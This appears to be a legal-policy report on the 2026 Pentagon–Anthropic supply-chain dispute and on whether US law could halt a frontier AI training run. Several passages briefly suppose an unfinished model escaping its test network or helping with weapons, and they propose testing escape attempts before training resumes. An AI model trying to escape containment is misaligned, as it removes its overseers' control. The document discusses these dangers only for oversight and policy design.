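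Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. This threat was much clearer than Michael's in October, because Anthropic knew what it had to do, by when, and what would follow if it did not.

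Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. President Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

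Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because the DPA would have treated the company as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats are not quite contradictory, since an army can depend on a product and distrust the firm that makes it. But it would be reckless to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software, and Hegseth ordered Anthropic to continue for up to six months.

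### How a supply-chain designation works

Neither post cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*. Hegseth later cited two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, in notices that Anthropic received on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive a written determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

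Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers might plant faults in military computer systems. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert the system. The secretary must complete several steps to exclude a supplier.

1. He consults procurement officials. The Pentagon's own regulations add a joint recommendation by senior officials, based on a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.
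2. He makes a written finding that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce the risk, and that no milder step would reasonably do the job.
3. He notifies committees of Congress, and explains which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not do.
4. He may then exclude the supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that control weapons or military forces.

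Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The head of any executive agency can use it. It requires similar findings but defines the risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. A supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before the agency decides. The agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The supplier then has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, to review the exclusion, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, which is why Anthropic had to fight in two courts at once.

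Unusually, Section 3252 also bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority" if the secretary limits disclosure of his determination. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, and the government filed its whole administrative record publicly anyway. A future secretary who kept his reasons secret might be harder to challenge.

### Who has to stop using the product

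On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts. The effect on a contractor depends on the statute. Suppose a company builds targeting software for the Pentagon and scheduling software for hospitals, and uses Claude in both businesses.

Under section 3252, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the targeting system but cannot restrict its use in the hospital business. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note for contractors, records that the Justice Department accepted this in court. Justice Department lawyers added that the designation would not stop the company's programmers from using Claude under a general licence to write code, even for a national security system.

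Section 4713 is riskier for the contractor. Its ban works through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids the use of an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warns that this phrase, read aggressively, might cover the programmers. National Law Review raises the possibility that it also covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the defence contract only indirectly, and expects some companies to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. The hospital software should still be outside the clause, but a company that runs both businesses with the same staff and computers may find it hard to separate them.

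Hegseth's announced boycott had no such limits. It would have made the company choose between all its Pentagon work and all its dealings with Anthropic, including the hospital business. His lawyers later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a boycott. They argued that he could not have meant it literally, although at an earlier hearing they had refused to agree to an injunction against the boycott.

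| Measure | Legal basis | Who had to stop | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction of 27 February | None cited | All federal agencies | Judge Lin held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had acted unlawfully in cutting off Anthropic |
| Hegseth's boycott of 27 February | None, as the government conceded | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Judge Lin held it unlawful |
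| Section 3252 designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems, within those systems | Judge Lin held it unlawful |
| Section 4713 exclusion | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon, and its contractors when they perform its contracts | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

The boycott did damage before any court could stop it. Law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. These companies had reason to be cautious. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have enforced an unlawful boycott by quietly not renewing the contracts of companies that ignored it.

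### Two courts and two results

On 26 March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction blocking the President's instruction, the boycott and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted, and broken the procurement statute. Anthropic lost only its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.

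The government's record gave little support for its use of the statute. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic and was not the official whom the regulations required to assess the risk. Nobody had discussed less intrusive measures. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, a risk that Lin thought many software suppliers posed. On 4 March, two days after he wrote the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he suspected Amodei of sabotage.

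The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, a two-judge majority upheld the exclusion.

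Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the words "otherwise manipulate". According to National Law Review, he held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. This fits poorly with the undisputed facts in the California case, where the two limits at issue were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. But Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority could treat that training as changing how the product works.

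On this reading the definition covers a very wide range of products, including frontier models, since every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and should mean something similarly hostile. Her argument seems stronger, because Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage if any change to a product's design were enough. The majority answered that Congress chose the words "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, when the narrower wording of section 3252 was already available.

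The agency must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. The majority was generous here too, accepting that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

The two rulings are largely compatible, because they concern different statutes and the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no hostile motive. They conflict, however, over the officials' motives. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract and made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, which favours the majority's view. But Amodei had already criticized military uses of AI in an essay and an interview, and the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions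 for two years without calling them a risk, which favours Lin's.

Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its challenge. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government was expected to appeal (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).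 At the start of December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but it had no legal basis for the wider boycott.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel a developer?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, so no court has considered such a use. Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The Pentagon routinely uses the first power by attaching a rating to its orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

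The government's case is strongest if it only wants to buy a model that the developer already sells. The statute covers any person the president finds capable of doing the work, and Anthropic was clearly capable of supplying Claude to the Pentagon, having done so for a year. Anthropic's best defence would come from the Commerce Department's rules. A supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic's ban on the two uses had been in its Pentagon terms from the beginning. The administration could reply that a usage limit is not a term of sale under the rule, or it could rewrite the rule, because the exception is not in the statute.

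The rules also let a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that kept its most dangerous model in-house would therefore have a good argument for refusing to hand it over, unless the Commerce Department changed the rules.

Changing the safeguards is harder to justify, and how much harder depends on the type of safeguard. For Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon could reasonably argue that deleting a contract clause requires no engineering and that it would get exactly the same model as before. That argument does not work for a refusal trained into the model, because removing it requires more training and produces a different product. The rules let a supplier decline to provide an item that it does not supply. The government would then have to argue that Title I covers custom development of new products, and it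 would also face the objection that it was making engineers build something they thought unsafe.

The government would use the DPA's allocation power to order a company to stop work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or not to use particular facilities. An official who wanted to halt a training run could cite this wording and add that the DPA defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which a dangerous model might attack.

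The opposing argument is stronger. Congress wrote Title I to get the military more of what it needs, and the rules reserve allocation for cases where supplies fall short or ordinary priority orders would cause serious disruption. The act also forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A model that does not yet exist is not in short supply. Advanced chips are scarce, so the government might lawfully divert a developer's chips to a military project, which would slow the developer's training as a side effect. But it would struggle to show that national defence required leaving those chips unused.

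### The 2023 reporting requirement

Section 705, in Title VII of the DPA, gives the president a more modest power to demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order required companies training very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

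The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take 30,000 chips about 39 days if each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second. The threshold was lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

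Critics thought Biden had stretched the act, because Congress meant section 705 for studying whether factories could meet military demand, not for supervising the safety of a new technology. The statute's wording is broad enough to make his use of it defensible, at least for questions about capabilities and security that bear on defence. Trump's revocation left section 705 untouched, so he or a later president could restore the reporting requirement without Congress. The government would then learn when a large training run was under way, but a developer that reported on time could keep training.

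### How much money was at stake?

The Pentagon could not have put much pressure on Anthropic by cancelling its contract alone. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported when it announced a funding round in February 2026. The percentage understates Anthropic's federal business, because the company had other government customers, some of them through partners.

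The boycott could have cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract. The company told the California court that all the measures together would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means only $2 billion, the loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value, and about 14% of annual revenue at February's rate. Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it gave this estimate, but the government offered no evidence against it. At $2 billion, the expected loss from a threatened boycott with a one-in-twenty chance of surviving in court would be about the same as the certain loss of the contract.

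The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of the harm, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since its exclusion. Lin answered a similar point by saying that her injunction had protected the company. Both can be right. Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force through the spring and summer, so the company seems to have been able to bear the lawful part of the sanction. The unlawful part could have done serious harm, but it lasted only a few weeks.

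A government that wanted to slow AI could still add conditions to its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and a successor could just as easily require suppliers to submit to outside testing or pause certain training runs. A company that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would probably have to agree, but a developer in Anthropic's position could refuse, lose 0.7% of its revenue and continue training.

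## Can the government stop a training run?

No federal statute clearly lets the government order an American company to stop training a model in the United States on its own chips. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The review covers a broad range of existing powers, including some that would face serious legal challenges. Some of these powers could still delay a training run or make it more expensive, and a president in a hurry might use one before the courts had ruled on whether doing so was legal.

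### What a large run needs

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

That speed is roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The whole cluster would then draw about 140 megawatts continuously, enough for well over 100,000 American homes, and use about 490 gigawatt-hours by the end of the run.

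Nobody can hide a site of this size, but outsiders can't see what the chips are computing. The same cluster could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of small experiments. Power use is a clue, because training keeps chips busy at all hours while customer demand varies with the time of day. If a developer mixed the two kinds of work, that pattern would be harder to see.

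| What officials want to know | What they could learn from outside | What they would need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster big enough? | Chip sales, building permits, the utility's records | How many chips work together on one job |
| Is a run under way? | Whether power use is steady | Logs of the jobs on the cluster |
| How far has it got? | A rough upper limit, from the electricity used | The count of operations so far |
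| How dangerous is the model? | Almost nothing | Tests of unfinished versions |

Stopping a training run is technically easy because developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can resume from one later. The main cost is idle hardware. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day.

### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

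Presidents rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law. By 2024 it had been the sole or main statute in 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, according to Bullock and colleagues. To use it, the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" transactions, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

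A developer that runs its own chips in Texas makes no such transaction. Government lawyers might point to its foreign shareholders, but a shareholder does not own the company's computers, and if any foreign shareholding were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large company in America. Sales to foreign customers are a stronger legal basis. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the president could make American developers pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad. That would give him leverage over a company that needs the revenue, but the company could finish its training run before it applied for the evaluation.

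IEEPA fits best when a foreign customer rents the chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for cyberattacks.

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to read IEEPA broadly. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling doesn't directly prevent an order to stop training, because such an order is not a tariff and the statute includes the verb "prohibit". But the Court's reasoning is less helpful to the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the majority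 described the statute's other verbs as suited to sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and training a model in Texas is not foreign commerce.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress before the executive takes a step of extraordinary economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts and two others applied it, and he found it "telling" that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs between 1977 and 2025. Nobody has used IEEPA to halt domestic computing either. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough without the doctrine. A president who used IEEPA against a purely domestic training run would probably lose under either approach.

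### Radio stations and cables

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires no foreign interest. Under section 606(c), a president who has proclaimed a war or national emergency may close or take over radio stations. The same power covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

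Computers emit radio waves in that range, and Bullock and colleagues think the definition could arguably cover most of the servers and data centres used for AI. They doubt, with good reason, that courts would agree. Congress added the words about devices in 1951, when it worried that enemy bombers might navigate by American signals, and the government would have to explain how a pilot could use emissions from servers that way.

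The official notes to section 606(c), on GovInfo, list an executive order on the use and control of radio stations dated 10 December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. Bullock and colleagues write that no president has ever used the section, but that may be true only of devices. The Department of Justice also once advised that the president could take over the country's radio stations under this power, though the statute requires him to compensate the owners. These precedents would help a president who wanted to close a broadcaster, but they have little to do with computing.

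Section 606(d) lets the president close any wire communication facility and remove its equipment during a "state or threat of war involving the United States", as quoted in PolicyRisk's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. He could cut a data centre's fibre links and disconnect its customers within minutes. This would stop a training run spread across several sites, but a run inside one building could continue because it needs no outside connection once the data has arrived. The government could argue that the cables between chips in one room are also a wire facility, but that reading would also let it close any office network in the country.

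### Secrecy laws

Two older statutes let the government keep dangerous knowledge secret, and a frontier model might contain such knowledge. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison.

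The act is easy to avoid because officials can issue an order only if a company applies for a patent, and developers keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets. An order also prohibits only disclosure of the method, so a developer could obey it and keep using the method for training.

The Atomic Energy Act applies whether or not anyone has filed an application. It restricts data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" even if a private person worked it out independently. A capable model might derive such data from public sources. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an expected violation, and Bullock and colleagues sketch how the Energy Department might build a permit system on these provisions. The department would declare by regulation that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce restricted data, and their developers would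 then need its permission.

They think this is somewhat unlikely, partly because a court might treat the permit as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The government has tried such a restraint once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after about six months because a newspaper had published similar material. A developer could also remove nuclear material from its training data, show that the model answers no weapons questions, and continue the run. The act might therefore limit the nuclear information in a model, but it is a poor tool for an official worried about a model's ability to hack computers or improve itself.

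### Permits and electricity

A data centre needs zoning approval and a grid connection, plus an air permit if it burns gas to make its own electricity. Counties, states and utilities make most of these decisions, so the president can't simply order them to refuse. They decide about land use, noise, emissions and grid stability. If a county refused a permit because it feared the AI model being trained there, it would have trouble defending that decision in court.

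Officials can use permits to delay a cluster that hasn't been built yet, but the 100,000 chips in the example are already running. Even with new data centres, companies don't always wait for permits. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre for about a year before the county granted an air permit in July 2025.

Cutting the electricity would stop a run immediately. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to accept cuts during a severe power shortage, and the example's cluster would use almost twice that much. The federal energy secretary can also direct how power companies generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. Both powers are meant to protect the supply to other customers, and officials would struggle to claim that a data centre with plenty of power was causing a shortage. The Trump administration has instead supported building data centres, with an order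 in July 2025 to speed up their federal permits.

Authors and publishers may have a more direct legal way to stop a training run than the president. If a court found training on copyrighted books unlawful, it could forbid it, which Bullock and colleagues thought might briefly halt large runs across the country. They put the possible damages in the cases against OpenAI above $15 billion. The risk looks smaller now because a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use. The company still agreed later to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies.

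### Could the president seize a data centre?

The closest precedent is President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the industry. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

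Lower courts still use Justice Jackson's concurring opinion to sort such cases. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president goes against what Congress wants. Congress has passed no law for or against stopping a training run, so a seizure would probably fall in the uncertain middle category. The government would argue that the danger was too urgent to wait for a vote. If a model were already attacking hospitals or power stations, judges would probably take that argument seriously. But Truman lost even though American troops were at war, and a forecast that an unfinished model will be dangerous is a weaker case than his.

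Seizure statutes won't help the government much in stopping a training run. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for military goods, but that power is meant to get goods made, so it is an awkward basis for shutting a plant down.

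An unlawful seizure might still interrupt training for a while. Truman held the mills for almost eight weeks, including more than a month after a trial judge ruled against him, because an appeals court suspended the judge's order. If a president seized the example's data centre and the courts took as long to end the seizure, it would interrupt a 145-day run for 55 days. Today's courts might move faster, especially since they can rely on *Youngstown*.

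Congress could lawfully nationalise a developer, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for it. Buying Anthropic at its reported valuation of over $900 billion would cost about as much as the US spends on defence in a year. People who predict government control of AI mostly expect something less formal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the most advanced work would end up in a national-security project, with the developers as partners or contractors. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected officials to build up control piece by piece. A developer that depended on such a project for money and chips might stop a run when asked, but other developers could still refuse.

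### The November rule on chips and rented computing power

In November 2026 the government limited some large training runs, but only those that restricted foreign companies carry out on American chips abroad. The new BIS rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing chip controls through "data centers in third countries".

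The licence requirement starts when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that this is about 800 H100s, or 200 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. A company with 800 H100s would take almost 50 years to complete the training run in the example.

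BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share workloads. It would therefore count the chips together if a Chinese developer rented 800 in each of a hundred places for one training run, because the run would need to link the sites. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers who use rented chips to train models for restricted companies. If a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a violation.

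BIS also regulates chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips to serve local banks and later rented them to a Chinese developer, its operator would need its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that already rent out this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content to users.

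All of this departs from BIS's old position on cloud computing, which was based on the provider shipping nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department considered regulating such services in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

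BIS now claims that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and that companies built data centres across South-East Asia on the understanding that rental was legal. As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That guidance was about who receives the chips. If BIS tries to punish past rentals, companies will have a good argument that they had no fair warning.

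BIS has a stronger legal basis for acting on future rentals than it had for its June letter to Anthropic. Somebody did export the chips, so BIS can put conditions on how their owners use them. Its regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country".

The same definition limits the rule to chips outside the United States. A chip that goes from Nvidia's American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, and a change in its use there is not a transfer. McGuire calls this a huge loophole and predicts that Chinese companies will move their rentals to Northern Virginia. He thinks the Commerce Department already has the authority to close it. IEEPA might also work, since a Chinese customer would supply the foreign interest it requires. Neither fix would restrict training by American developers.

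### What Congress would have to enact

Congress can regulate a domestic industry of this size, and some of the industry is willing to work with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. To make a halt enforceable, a statute would have to define which training runs it covers, let inspectors check them, give someone the power to stop a run, and set out how the company could resume it.

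**The law needs a compute threshold** so that a company can tell before it starts training whether the law applies. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's revoked reporting order, would cover the example run, which would pass it on day 29. The law would have to cover planned runs, or the developer could train for four weeks before telling anyone. It should also add up the operations used in all stages that build on the same model, since a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into six small ones.

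A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of the models themselves, as American law often does in insurance and finance. That would work well for deciding which companies to inspect, but a stop order has to apply to a specific training run, so Congress would probably need both a test for companies and a test for runs.

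**Inspection.** Inspectors would need access to the developer's job logs and the right to count chips and interview staff. They could check the developer's account against the electricity meter. At the example's efficiency, a gigawatt-hour powers about 10²⁴ operations, so a reported run of 10²⁶ operations should have used about 100 gigawatt-hours. If the meter showed 490, the developer would have to explain what else the chips were doing. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, but they can get one without evidence of wrongdoing if they follow a neutral inspection plan. Congress could adopt the same system for AI inspections.

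Congress could let the government order a company to stop a training run, much as federal mine inspectors can already clear a mine. An inspector who finds an imminent danger orders miners out at once, and they stay out until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. An AI statute would have to define what counts as an imminent danger, such as an unfinished model that breaks out of its test network or one that gives reliable help with a biological weapon. The company would have to preserve its checkpoints so the work isn't lost, and lock them up so it can't quietly continue training elsewhere.

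The penalty has to be large enough to deter a company from defying the order. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would cover only about three minutes of computing time in the example. The company also needs a court hearing within days, because a mistaken order that lasted a month would waste $144 million of chip time at the assumed price while the company's rivals kept training.

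A developer would probably also claim that the order violated its freedom of speech. Courts have treated source code as protected expression, but Bullock and colleagues think the case for regulating weights may be stronger, because weights control what a computer does and people can't read them.

Anthropic had no restart test to meet in June and had to negotiate its way out of the export controls. Drug regulation offers a better model. When the Food and Drug Administration halts a clinical trial, it must tell the company why. Once the company has responded to every problem, the agency has 30 days to answer.

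The test for resuming training is much harder to write for AI, because nobody has an accepted way to prove that a frontier model is safe. If Congress demanded such proof, a temporary halt would become a ban, but if it required only a written plan, the company could restart after a week of paperwork. A sensible middle course is to tie the test to the reason for the stop. For example, if a model had escaped its test network, the developer would repair the network, and inspectors would watch the same model try repeatedly to get out. The developer could resume training if every attempt failed. A company could pass this test, though passing would not show that the model was safe in other ways.

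### Could the work move abroad?

The obvious objection to a statutory halt is that developers would train in other countries, as Chinese companies already have. Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on American servers in Thailand.

If a training run in Texas were stopped, an American developer that already had a second cluster in Malaysia could resume it there the same day. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights might take up 14 terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second would carry in about three hours.

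Current export rules would do little to prevent this. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the supplier files monthly reports. The November rule also removed the export control on advanced model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To prevent it, BIS would have to send the company an individual letter within a few hours.

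Congress could close most of these gaps by applying the halt to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. To escape it, a developer would have to leave the country with its researchers and find a government willing to host it. It would still need American chips, and BIS has just shown that it can put conditions on chips that are already abroad. If it had no spare cluster, it would also need a new 140-megawatt site, which usually takes a year or more to build. Few companies would do all that to avoid a pause of several weeks.

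These replies are much weaker when the rivals are foreign, because foreign developers would not have to stop. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Even if BIS cut off access to all of those chips, Chinese developers would keep the other three-fifths of their computing power, and McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries the rule does not cover. A 30-day halt would delay the example's run by about a fifth of its length, and a developer with a comfortable lead could still stay ahead. A year-long halt would be very hard to defend in Washington unless China had agreed to stop too.

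## What can prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission do?

President Trump thinks the country can restrain AI developers without a new law. "You know what the guardrail is? The Department of Justice," he told Time magazine in an interview published on 1 October 2026, A News reported. He also named the FBI as a guardrail and said regulation could put American technology companies out of business.

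Five weeks later Trump gave an example in a 6 November interview with Ross Douthat for the CBS programme 60 Minutes. He said officials had received a report of somebody "doing something bad with AI". They had phoned to tell this person to expect jail the next morning and to "give your wife a kiss good night", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*. Trump said the person then "totally changed everything". When Douthat asked if this was the leader of a major AI company, Trump answered "one of the big ones".

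Trump is the only source for the story. SMARTmania's Czech report *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“* says that CBS published the transcript that Sunday and that nobody had publicly confirmed the story. IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* notes that Trump gave no name, date or criminal allegation, and that the White House and the Justice Department did not immediately answer Business Insider's questions.

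If the call did happen, officials could have carried out the threat of arrest only with probable cause to believe that the person had committed a particular crime. A felony charge would normally also have needed a grand jury's approval. Doing something bad with AI is not a crime in itself. Trump said he did not think the person had acted maliciously, but that would not necessarily have protected an executive accused of hacking, because the computer crime law requires intent, not malice.

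### When an AI agent breaks in

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Under its broadest provision, prosecutors must prove four things beyond a reasonable doubt.

1. The defendant accessed a protected computer, which includes practically any computer on the internet.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond it.
3. The defendant obtained information as a result.
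4. The access was intentional.

The maximum sentence is one year in prison for a first offence. It rises to five years if the defendant acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

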